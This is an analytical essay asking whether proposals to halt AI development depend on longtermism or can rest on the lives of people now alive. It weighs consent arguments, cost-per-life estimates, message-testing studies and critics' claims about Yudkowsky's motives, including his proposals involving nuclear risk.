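In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has just started to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

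This objection applies even when nobody dies. If the driver jumped without asking and landed safely, the passengers would still have good reason to be furious. Häggström's historical example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Physicists had considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and thought it probably wouldn't. They were right, but they weren't certain, and the rest of the world had no say.

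The objection also doesn't depend on future people. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but calls it "an impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI, because he thinks AI may kill us and everyone we love by 2030.

Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to need permission, because every car journey puts strangers in a little danger. People disagree about where the line is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't give his, but thinks the present risk is far above it. He also warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

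Doctors need a patient's informed consent, but that rule is hard to extend to the whole world. If every person could veto a project that affected them, almost no large project could go ahead. Without a veto, individuals couldn't opt out, so the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it would be wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In his later essay on Bostrom's paper, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

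A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't give each person the choice the taxi passengers had. If 60% of the world agreed, 3.3 billion people would still face a risk they hadn't accepted, many of them children too young to understand the question.

The main objection is that a halt also makes life-and-death decisions for people without asking them. Some people who died during the halt would have accepted the risk from AI in return for a cure. Bostrom compares developing AI to surgery on a patient who may also die if the operation is delayed.

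One answer is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. This is only a partial answer, because governments that enforced a halt would be stopping other people from developing a treatment, not just failing to supply one themselves. A better answer is that this treatment would put everyone at risk, including people who don't choose it. Many of us would let a dying man try a dangerous experimental drug, but not one with a 10% chance of killing everyone in his town. Surgeons also need a patient's consent to operate, even when they are sure the operation would lengthen the patient's life.

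One critic of Bostrom's paper imagines a superintelligence that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years each, slightly more than the 40 that people have left now, so under Bostrom's simplest model it would be worth building, though most people would call that mass murder. Bostrom's defenders could say that the model wasn't designed for such a case, but the case still shows that a higher average lifespan isn't enough to justify killing people who never agreed to the gamble.

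The consent argument can support a halt even when the risk is too low for the present-lives argument to do so. At a 2% probability of catastrophe, launching might well raise life expectancy, yet people could reasonably refuse. But the consent argument supports a halt only until people agree to the risk. If a well-informed majority voted to accept a 10% risk, most of Häggström's objection would disappear, though the expected deaths would still be 820 million.

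The argument from consent is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's most drastic measures. Airstrikes that might start a nuclear war would endanger billions of people who haven't agreed to that risk either. An elected government can claim some authority to take risks on behalf of its own citizens, but much less to take them on behalf of people living near another country's data centre.

### Losing control but staying alive

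AI might take control of the world permanently without killing everyone. Some effective altruists argue that only longtermists have a reason to worry about such a catastrophe, while people focused on the present can share only the concern about extinction, because existential risk is defined in terms of humanity's long-term potential.

In some existential catastrophes, hardly anybody alive today would lose anything. Humanity might, for example, live comfortably for a million years but never settle other stars. But if machines took over in 2035, billions of people now alive would spend the rest of their lives under them. The definition of an existential catastrophe determines which events count as one, but those events can also be bad for reasons the definition doesn't include.

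The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of the dangers of AI, describes the loss of human agency mostly in terms of individual lives. Its definition, reproduced in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, mentions people "losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory". The website Keep The Future Human gives examples. AI might outperform most workers at everything they can do, even after they retrain. AI faster and cleverer than they are might watch each of them individually. The most convincing voices in politics might not be human, and generals might have to defer to AI or lose the war. All of this could happen within the lifetimes of people who are now middle-aged.

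We can roughly estimate how much this adds to the case for a halt. Suppose a 10% existential risk consists of a 5% risk of extinction and a 5% risk of permanent AI control, and that people would give up a quarter of their remaining years to avoid living under such control. Living under AI control would then be about a quarter as bad for them as dying. The 5% risk of AI control would be equivalent to about 100 million expected deaths, on top of the 410 million expected from extinction.

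Nobody knows how the risk divides between human extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) doesn't give separate estimates, because every version of its question on extinction combined the two.

It is even harder to say how bad it would be. A cruel regime could be worse than death, but a kind one might cure every disease and keep people healthy for centuries. Someone who cared only about their health and happiness might prefer the kind regime to the world they live in now. To object to it, a person has to value making their own decisions, or taking part in governing their society, for its own sake, as many people do. The change might seem smaller to people who already live under governments they can't remove, though they would lose the hope of something better.

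The fear of losing control supports a halt until developers can show that people would stay in charge. Some forms of this fear support narrower rules, such as requiring human officers to command weapons. The fear is a weaker reason for a halt that needs a powerful worldwide authority to enforce it, because Bostrom fears that such an authority could itself become totalitarian.

Longtermism affects how much it matters whether the loss is permanent. A woman of seventy would lose about as much from an AI takeover that lasted thirty years as from one that lasted forever, unless the machines also extended her life. If only people now alive count, a takeover that their grandchildren could reverse is nearly as bad as a permanent one. A strong longtermist would worry far more about the permanent one, and might accept several decades of machine rule to avoid it.

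## Do advocates speak of present lives because it persuades better?

Some longtermists speak of present lives because it persuades better. In 2022, effective altruists discussed on their forum whether to say less to outsiders about future generations and simply warn them that AI might kill them. This gives critics some reason to suspect that the present-lives argument is longtermism in more appealing words. But an argument chosen because it persuades can still be enough on its own. Message tests also suggest that extinction isn't especially persuasive, so an advocate who cared only about winning support would probably talk about jobs and children's safety instead.

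### Leading with the listener's death

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander complained that effective altruists often began by asking people whether they should care about their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as about themselves. He thought this was an inefficient way to worry someone about a machine that might soon kill them and everyone they know. He also expected that starting with the near-term danger would attract more useful objections. Listeners would ask whether they were likely to die soon, instead of whether anyone can know how our actions will affect the year 30,000.

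*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, offers some support for this. About a quarter of Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. The common objections were that other problems matter more and that AI couldn't cause extinction.

Another forum member repeated Alexander's case that August, after hearing the economist Tyler Cowen interview MacAskill about longtermism. Cowen doubted, among other things, that adding up consequences still works as a moral method when populations are enormous. The forum member thought none of Cowen's doubts would have come up if MacAskill had defended only reducing the risk of extinction.

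Yglesias, who writes from outside the movement, reached a similar view in his Slow Boring article. Suppose someone studying malaria nets discovered a parasite likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. They would need to convince people that the parasite was real, but they wouldn't need to convert anyone to the charitable outlook that led them to study malaria.

Some organisations changed their language too. In *EA and longtermism not a crux for saving the world* (2023), Claire Zabel urged recruiters to emphasise existential risk more and effective altruism and longtermism less. In *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, Tom Barnes noted that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had replaced "longtermism" with "GCR", for global catastrophic risks, in the name of one of its teams. He guessed that concern about public relations was almost the only reason for such changes. *Rethink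 Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records an Open Philanthropy grant of $88,240 for experiments on how the public responds to different branding of effective altruism and longtermism.

This is good evidence that some longtermists chose their words for effect, because they said so to one another. It is much weaker evidence about calls for a halt. Alexander wrote his post almost a year before Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, and he and his critics were discussing how to recruit people and raise money for work on existential risk. A debate on an effective altruist forum also doesn't show why a senator or an actor who has never visited the forum wants to ban superintelligence.

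Some people in the movement also seem to believe the argument about present lives themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that the risks from AI are so large and so neglected that they would deserve attention even without the argument from vast numbers of future people. He was less sure this would hold if the risks were very small, and he had mixed feelings about whether creating a good life is as valuable as preventing an early death.

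### The price of a life

Alexander thought that longtermists and people who care only about the present would rarely disagree in practice. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for $30 million. He thought that $30 million spent on preventing an apocalypse could probably achieve much better odds than one in a million.

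Eli Lifland, another effective altruist, found this convergence suspicious and tested it in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. He pointed out that $30 million for one chance in a million is the same rate as $3 billion for one in 10,000. That is only three times the maximum a proposed fund for reducing existential risk aimed to pay, so Alexander's claim of "much better" wasn't obviously true. He then estimated what it costs to save a life in several ways, counting only people now alive.

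| Cause | How Lifland reached the figure | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk of extinction | $375 |
| Animal welfare | About ten times as effective as global health | $450 for the equivalent of a human life |
| Preventing pandemics | A published estimate of about $104,000, made roughly a hundred times more optimistic | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of a war that kills 5 billion | $1,250 |
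| Global health, such as malaria nets | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 |

For AI, he started from an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would last thirty years and took the 10% from Ord:

$3 billion / (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375.

AI safety comes out cheapest, at a twelfth of the cost of global health. Lifland nevertheless called the causes roughly equal, because many of the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. He concluded that someone who counts only present people would struggle to justify putting AI far ahead of everything else, though he didn't conclude that they should ignore it.

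A commenter who had written about these costs for 80,000 Hours partly agreed. They calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it costs less than $234 billion. The first point might cost $10 billion, making it more than twenty times as cost-effective as those charities. But after the cheapest opportunities ran out, the next point might cost over $100 billion and be less than twice as cost-effective. The commenter expected returns to end up 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion dollars. If returns fell that far from Lifland's figure for AI, the cost of saving a life would rise to between $3,750 and $37,500, and malaria nets would usually save lives for less.

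Another commenter noticed that Lifland had counted all 8 billion people now alive, although many of them would die of other causes before a catastrophe later this century. If AI killed everyone thirty years from now, about 1.9 billion of those 8 billion would already be dead, and the cost per life would rise from $375 to about $490, slightly more than Lifland's figure for animals. But the same correction weakens the case for animal welfare far more. A farmed chicken lives between 40 days and two years, so most of the chickens that a campaign would help haven't hatched yet and wouldn't count if only existing creatures did.

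Alexander replied that nobody outside the movement chooses like this. He said that if an ordinary person had to choose between preventing the death of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages, the calculation wouldn't affect their answer.

### A donor's dollar and a government's halt

Lifland asked where a donor's next dollar does the most good, but a government considering a halt has to ask whether it would do its people more good than harm. A policy can pass that test even if a donor could save lives more cheaply elsewhere.

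Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme, for example, would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation on their cautious assumptions, or one for every $80,000. That is about 18 times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life, so a donor who counts only present people should buy malaria nets. But the programme would cost the US government about $2.2 million for each American life saved, well below even the lowest official value of a life, $7 million. Lifland accepted that spending on existential risk could pass this kind of cost-benefit test. His only objection was that effective altruists should compare it with the best opportunities anywhere in the world, not with what the US government is willing to pay.

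Deciding on a halt is even less like a donor's choice, because little of what society would give up is money that would otherwise buy malaria nets. Diminishing returns also apply differently, because a ban on large training runs isn't a series of grants like those for safety research, where the thousandth may achieve much less than the first. Lifland's figures matter to a donor deciding whether to fund a campaign for a halt, but they don't help a government decide whether to impose one.

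The same difference exists for individuals. Lifland thought that someone who cared only about themselves and their family would do better to enjoy life than to spend it on AI safety, presumably because one researcher changes the risk so little. But voting for a treaty that might keep the whole family alive would take that person almost no effort.

Yglesias found the idea of a single top priority "a little bit fake." He gave a tenth of his subscription revenue to global health and wrote an occasional column about AI. He didn't see how giving less to global health would let him help much more with AI. He also noted that the new money for preventing catastrophes had come on top of the money for global health.

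### Is it honest to leave out the other reason?

Lifland told Alexander that it felt "intellectually dishonest to some extent" to recruit people by claiming that future people make no difference to the conclusion, since that claim might be false. In the same exchange, Alexander wrote that what longtermism he had came from a feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland thought the pitch would be more honest if it included this. He suggested that advocates begin with the danger, make clear that it is near, and then add that they also care about the long future humanity could have. Alexander had partly agreed in his original post, where he wrote that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so.

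Leaving out a reason is misleading only if the remaining reasons aren't enough. An advocate who cares about future people, but thinks AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, can argue for a thirty-year halt by mentioning only people now alive. This doesn't mislead listeners, because those lives are enough to justify the halt. If the advocate puts the risk at 10%, present lives alone don't justify a halt that long, assuming superintelligence would practically end ageing. An advocate who knew this and still said only "AI might kill you" would be hiding the reason their case depended on. Habryka, by contrast, told readers that he would support less if future people didn't count.

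Lifland worried most about being honest with recruits, less with donors and least with policymakers. For a halt, this order seems wrong, because recruits can leave if they discover a reason they weren't told, while a country is bound by a law even if nobody explained the government's reasons for passing it.

MacAskill raised a more practical objection in a long reply to Alexander, arguing that people should promote their goals and not merely the means, because the best means can change. If campaigners who want to spare animals tell people to eat less meat for their health, those people may switch from beef to chicken, which kills far more animals for the same amount of meat. Similarly, people who hear about AI only as a danger or a benefit to themselves might decide that it could give them "a digital immortality of bliss", judge the risk worth taking and want it sooner. Bostrom's 2026 paper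 shows that this worry was reasonable. MacAskill also feared that supporters who had joined out of fear for their lives would lose interest if AI progress slowed.

### Which message works better?

The message tests published since then give little support to the idea that extinction persuades best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

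Trippenbach and his colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and then to push for audits, safety tests and liability rules that would also reduce the larger risks. They clearly choose this message for its effect, and it leads campaigners away from the present-lives argument. They suggest that a stark message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may fail because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, though they admit that they have no direct evidence of this effect for AI.

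The ranking only compares how compelling people found the messages, so a message can come last and still win some support. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe the existential theme as one of "diffuse or long-term threats", so their result may not apply to a warning as personal as Alexander's.

Focus groups of conservatives and liberals gave a similar result in the summer of 2026. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story that worked best with both groups began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and mentioned catastrophe only at the end. The story was an argument for safety guardrails, which are much milder than a halt.

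People also more readily believe that AI threatens future generations than that it threatens them. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2021 survey in which 69% of Americans agreed that AI may harm future generations, 65% that it may harm people in the United States, and 51% that it may harm them personally. Advocates who wanted easy agreement might therefore do better to mention future generations.

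The word "longtermism" polls badly. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked about 1,200 British adults how much they liked various causes and ideas. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and reducing global catastrophic risk came top, and longtermism came last by a wide margin. About 70% of people would have preferred the next-lowest item to it. Longtermism was also unpopular in a survey of about 2,100 Americans, whether they saw the word, a description or both. The description may have put some of them off, since it mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away".

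Alexander seems to have been right about the label. But MacAskill cited earlier tests by the same group in which one of the three most successful messages was about ensuring a good future for "our children's children" and their children. Perhaps people dislike longtermism as a doctrine but still like its concern for future generations. Such reactions are hard to predict. A prediction market on six of Rethink Priorities' results got four of them wrong.

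None of these studies compares a warning that AI will kill people now alive with a warning that it will prevent future generations from existing. Neuroscience News describes three experiments with 10,800 participants, but the researchers compared headlines about catastrophe with headlines about AI's immediate harms and its benefits. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of an audience at Harvard before and after Soares spoke about extinction. Everyone heard the same talk, so the survey can't separate the effects of his reasons.

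The closest comparison is a study of climate messages. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 parents read either a factual report or an AI-written letter from the future. The letter was either in the voice of a child and personalised for the parent, or in the voice of an unrelated person. Parents who read either kind of letter were no more willing to support climate policies than those who read the report, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's. This is a reason not to assume that Yudkowsky won many people over by writing about Nina, although a letter about the future climate is very different from a warning that a child may not live to grow up.

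## Do critics misattribute the source of these proposals?

Critics are wrong if they mean that the case for a halt always depends on longtermism. They have a stronger case when they say that longtermists helped spread the fear of superintelligence, and they have good evidence that Yudkowsky cares about more than the people now alive. But they often don't say which of these claims they are making, and one of their best-known papers is about why people want to build AI, not why they want to stop it.

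### What the critics say

The philosopher Émile Torres promoted longtermism for about a decade before deciding in 2019 that it would be disastrous if many people believed it. In the 2023 Truthdig essay *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres argues against Yudkowsky that people who expect a utopia of almost infinite value, and who judge actions by adding up their consequences, can persuade themselves to do nearly anything to protect it. Torres had already noticed such ideas in Bostrom's papers. In 2002 Bostrom wanted to keep pre-emptive attacks as an option, and in 2013 he argued that a tiny cut in existential risk might be worth more than saving billions of lives. When Yudkowsky asked governments to risk a nuclear exchange, Torres concluded that the danger was no longer hypothetical.

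This argument shows at most that longtermism can lead people to support extreme measures, not that everyone who supports them must be a longtermist. Someone who thinks smoking is a sin has a reason to ban cigarettes, but most people who want a ban are worried about cancer.

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined a broader label, TESCREAL, which Torres now prefers. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, expands it as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want people to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, a community that Yudkowsky founded, try to improve their reasoning and decisions.

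In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres ask where the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) came from. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces the paper, describes the question as what "motivates the drive to attempt to build it". A summary by Globaia says the paper is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas. Time likewise describes Gebru as studying the ideological roots of technologists trying to build AGI. The paper may be right about these technologists, but a critic who cites it to explain calls for a halt needs a further argument.

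The science writer Adam Becker covers similar ground in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires' hopes for superintelligence and space colonies rest on poor science and a faith that technology will save us. He is also sceptical of the prediction that superintelligence will kill us. Both arguments for a halt rely on that prediction, so his objection is equally strong with or without longtermism.

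Other writers link fear of AI to longtermism more briefly. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, says that the "doomer camp was birthed out of" longtermism. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* explains the fear through MacAskill's concern for the countless people who may live over the coming millennia. By this reasoning, if there is even a small chance that AI will destroy them, preventing that should be treated as being as important as fighting climate change.

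| Critic | Claim | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Torres in Truthdig, 2023 | Yudkowsky would let billions die to keep a chance of utopia. | Motive |
| Gebru and Torres, 2024 | Utopian ideologies with roots in eugenics drive the race to build AI. | Origin and motive, but of building AI |
| Becker, 2025 | A faith in technology lies behind both the hopes and the fears. | Motive, and the forecast itself |
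| Torres in Truthdig, 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares hide their wish for posthumans to replace us. | Motive |
| Haldar | The people who fear AI got the idea from longtermism. | Origin |
| Prospect | A small risk matters because so many future people are at stake. | Closest to logical dependence |

### Shared institutions and money

Torres's best evidence about the proposals' origins is a list of institutions. The 2023 blog post *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* reproduces long passages of an earlier Torres essay that contains this list. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Ord worked there, and MacAskill held positions there and at two other longtermist institutes. Nick Beckstead was a research associate at Bostrom's institute and an officer at Open Philanthropy. By Torres's count, effective altruists could draw on $46 billion in committed funding.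 Elon Musk gave Bostrom's institute $1.5 million through the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

Longtermist research has contributed to public campaigns against AI, which is a reason to also look for estimates of extinction risk from outside the longtermist network.

But the same network includes people who build AI. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, has said that effective altruism's overall effect on the danger from AI was probably good, though he was very unsure. When asked about the bad parts, he criticised Anthropic and its close ties to effective altruists, especially Open Philanthropy. Their common background can't explain why MIRI demands a halt and Anthropic rejects one.

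Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk, makes this point with a more extreme pair. Gebru and Torres apply their label both to Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI indefinitely, and to the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay it have the blood of sick children on their hands. Brennan agrees that the two men share assumptions, for instance that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to have much in common, though nobody could work out from those shared beliefs how a particular American votes.

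Torres could reply that shared assumptions matter because they limit the debate. If everyone involved expects to build a superintelligence one day, nobody asks whether people should want one at all. That is a good criticism of the past twenty years of debate, but it isn't an objection to halting AI and might even be a reason for a longer halt.

### Enough survivors to reach the stars

The strongest single piece of evidence about motive is Yudkowsky's reply to a question on social media a few days after his essay appeared in TIME. Someone noted that he had brought up the risk of nuclear war, and asked how many people were "allowed to die to prevent AGI". He answered that there should be enough survivors, living close enough together, to form "a viable reproductive population", with a margin for error and a lasting supply of food. He added, "So long as that's true, there's still a chance of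 reaching the stars someday."

Torres points out that a viable population could be as small as 150 people, though a more cautious estimate is 40,000. Torres concludes that Yudkowsky would therefore let more than eight billion people die so that the survivors' descendants could settle the galaxy.

A simple calculation shows that Yudkowsky's answer does value something besides the number of present lives saved. If AI has a probability *p* of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive, then someone who counts only those people should accept up to

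p × 8.2 billion deaths

to prevent it. At least (1 − p) × 8.2 billion people therefore have to survive.

| Catastrophe probability | Fewest survivors that make prevention worthwhile, if only present lives count |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion |
| 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99.5% | 41 million |
| 99.9995% | 41,000 |

Two years later, Yudkowsky told a journalist that the probability of extinction was 99.5%. At that probability, a person who counts only present lives would want at least 41 million people to survive if the AI were stopped, about a thousand times the cautious estimate of a viable population. If only 40,000 would survive, letting the AI go ahead would save more lives on average, unless the person were at least 99.9995% certain that it would cause extinction.

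Even certainty that everyone would otherwise die wouldn't explain Yudkowsky's answer. In that case, saving one person would be better than saving nobody, whether or not the survivors could have children or lived near each other. Yudkowsky set his minimum number of survivors by what the species needs to continue. Someone might do that out of loyalty to past generations or concern for the next few, but he gave the chance of reaching the stars as his reason.

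He later deleted the reply because he worried that people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike. This doesn't suggest that he had changed his mind about what matters.

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI policy, offers the best defence of remarks like this in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*. Some people, especially philosophers, are used to considering a claim separately from its implications. Listeners in policy debates rarely do this, and often hear a judgement about what is valuable as support for some action. On this reading, Yudkowsky was comparing two horrifying outcomes, and his readers thought he was describing a plan. Yudkowsky also makes a point of answering strange hypothetical questions, and once joked that he would lose his "magic powers" if he ever failed to answer one honestly.

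This defence works well against the accusation that Yudkowsky wants a nuclear war, but much less well against the claim about his motives, because a person's honest comparison of two outcomes is good evidence of what they value. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that nuclear powers already threaten devastation to prevent the other side's victory. Another replied that threatening devastation to deter someone is different from preferring it, and that Yudkowsky seemed to have expressed a preference.

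Torres also omits that, on Yudkowsky's forecast, the eight billion people would die anyway, along with the survivors. Saying that he would sacrifice them for the stars suggests that they would otherwise live. Torres can answer that Yudkowsky chose to justify the deaths by mentioning the stars, when he could have said that everyone would otherwise die.

His proposal depends much less on the distant future than his reply does. He asked governments to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, and on his forecast, saving people now alive is enough to justify that risk. Even the war that would kill 5.5 billion people would leave about 2.7 billion alive, far more than the 41 million in the table. His concern for the distant future would make a difference only in a much worse war.

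### What else Yudkowsky has said

Torres's 2025 Truthdig review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains even clearer evidence. In a conversation with Daniel Faggella, whom Torres calls an outright extinctionist, Yudkowsky imagined a case in which sacrificing all of humanity was the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life. "I would ultimately make that trade-off," he said, though he insisted that we don't face it. He also told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he didn't mind being replaced by a better organism, but he was worried that the replacement wouldn't be better.

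Nobody who counted only present lives could accept Yudkowsky's trade-off, so the critics are right that the present-lives argument isn't his only reason for caring about AI. They can show this from what he has said openly in recorded conversations.

Torres goes further and says that Yudkowsky and Soares don't care whether our species dies out. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears whether or not it leaves posthuman descendants, from final extinction, in which it leaves none. Torres thinks the two men object only to final extinction, and use the word "humanity" in a way that hides this from their readers.

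The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. Someone who would give up one good thing for a greater one can still care deeply about the first. In another conversation that Torres quotes, Yudkowsky considers whether future parents should have ordinary human children at all, and suggests leaving the whole Earth as a park. But he also sees a case for letting people who already exist choose eternal youth without any changes to their brains, so he doesn't seem indifferent to whether they live. There is even less evidence about Soares, mostly joint texts about filling the stars "with fun and wonder".

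One of the quotations Torres uses to show how extreme Yudkowsky is counts against explaining his extremism by longtermism. When asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan laboratory that was studying pathogens in 2019, Yudkowsky said he probably would have if he could have kept it secret, because he thought there was about a 50% chance that the laboratory had killed a few million people. The answer is alarming, but a few million deaths, though terrible, don't threaten humanity's long-term future. He was willing to consider extreme and illegal force to prevent a tiny fraction of the deaths he expects AI to cause.

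Torres also quotes the minutes of an AI safety workshop held in Berkeley in late 2022, where participants suggested copying the terrorist Ted Kaczynski and killing AI researchers. Torres says it isn't clear how serious they were. The suggestion to copy Kaczynski appears under a heading about producing safe AI before unsafe AI "kills everyone". The minutes also mention the good things that people would lose if they never built AI, but in this document, at least, that loss is a reason not to stop it.

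The critics' best reply is that motives matter even when an argument doesn't depend on them. Two people may agree that governments should destroy a dangerous data centre, but disagree about whether to do it if millions of people are likely to die as a result. Citizens who support a treaty because they want their children to live should know whether its enforcers would accept mass deaths as long as enough people survived to repopulate. This is a good reason to let elected governments make such decisions and to write limits on the use of force into the treaty, as MIRI did in its 2025 draft, but it doesn't settle whether there should be a treaty.

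One man's motives are also weak evidence of why other people agree with part of his proposal. The tens of thousands who signed the 2025 statement include actors, clergy and politicians, and the critics offer no evidence that many signatories have thought about settling the galaxy.

### The lunatic in Germany

Torres's clearest argument about what longtermism can justify comes from Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons*. Häggström imagines the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a weapon to destroy humanity, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström wrote that if the president takes Bostrom's numbers literally, he might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Torres finds this "eerily similar" to what Yudkowsky advocates.

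The two cases differ in the probability of extinction, and that determines whether the argument depends on future people. Among people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to about 8,200 expected deaths. Germany has about 84 million inhabitants, so a president who counted only present lives would be killing about 10,000 people for every one he could expect to save. Only an enormous number of future lives could make the attack seem worthwhile.

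If the lunatic had a 1% chance of success, the expected deaths would be 82 million, roughly the population of Germany. At 99.5%, they would be almost 8.2 billion. Most people would still say that the president may not massacre a country, because ethics involves more than counting deaths. But at 99.5%, he could reach the terrible conclusion that he may do so without considering future generations. Yudkowsky also proposes attacking a building whose location is known, which would normally kill far fewer people than massacring a country, unless the other country retaliated.

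Prospect makes a similar mistake when it explains the fear of AI by saying that even a small chance of losing so many future people would matter. That is a real argument, and someone who put the risk at one in a million would need it to justify the fear. Yudkowsky isn't making it, because he doesn't think the chance is small.

Brennan argues that tiny probabilities are hardly anybody's reason for working on AI risk. People who worry about it usually expect superintelligence long before 2100. Philosophers discuss whether one should kill four people to lower the risk of extinction by a tiny amount, but they mostly treat the conclusion as a paradox and look for a way to avoid it. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become too strange or horrible.

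Brennan admits that effective altruists can't give a principled reason for following their theory's implications to one point and no further. This strengthens Torres's case, because if people hold a theory that implies atrocities and only their own good sense restrains them, outsiders have to trust that good sense. Brennan answers that human reasoning is fallible, and that a person who concludes that genocide is justified is far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. This is sensible, and it applies just as well to a present-lives argument that ends in a nuclear war.

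### Is the dispute only about facts?

Brennan argues that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about how dangerous AI is, and that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it." In Brennan's view, someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

Brennan is right about Yudkowsky's case but overgeneralizes. If the risk of extinction is 99.5%, counting future people adds almost nothing to the case for a halt, but if the risk is 10%, a thirty-year halt is hard to justify by counting only people alive today.

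Critics could therefore make a good case against people who put the risk at a few percent, want development stopped for decades and say in public only that AI might kill us all. Such people may well be relying on longtermism. The best-known critics have instead concentrated on Yudkowsky, but the charge that the argument logically depends on longtermism is weakest in his case.

Brennan also defends Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war. Almost anything one nuclear power does to another can affect that risk. Western countries accepted some nuclear risk when they helped Ukraine after Russia invaded, and few people thought this showed a fanatical devotion to the distant future. Brennan concludes that Yudkowsky's argument is no different from calculations governments have made since 1945.

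The comparison with aid to Ukraine shows that ordinary politicians accept some risk of nuclear war for stakes much smaller than human extinction. But Yudkowsky's proposal is more unusual than Brennan suggests. The countries that helped Ukraine were answering an invasion, while Yudkowsky wants an alliance to announce that it will bomb a facility in a country that hasn't attacked anyone and never signed the treaty. He has called this extraordinary himself, but he thinks a forecast of extinction justifies it, and governments that don't share the forecast have no reason to agree.

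### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In the 2023 essay, Torres also cites Bostrom's argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that governments should seriously consider a highly invasive system of worldwide surveillance. Critics often treat the paper as a prime example of longtermist extremism.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology continues to advance, people will eventually discover something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. For example, anyone with a basic laboratory might learn how to make a deadly virus. He discusses surveillance and stronger global governance as possible ways to prevent such a disaster.

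He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. This definition doesn't involve astronomical value, and one can want to prevent that many deaths without considering people living on other planets.

By Torres's account, a strict longtermist shouldn't care much about a disaster of this size. In the essay that *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* reproduces, Torres says that even a climate catastrophe that cut the population by 75% for two thousand years would seem like a small blip to a longtermist, much as a toe stubbed at age two would to a man of ninety. If Bostrom had cared only about humanity's long-term potential, 15% would have been a strange threshold to choose.

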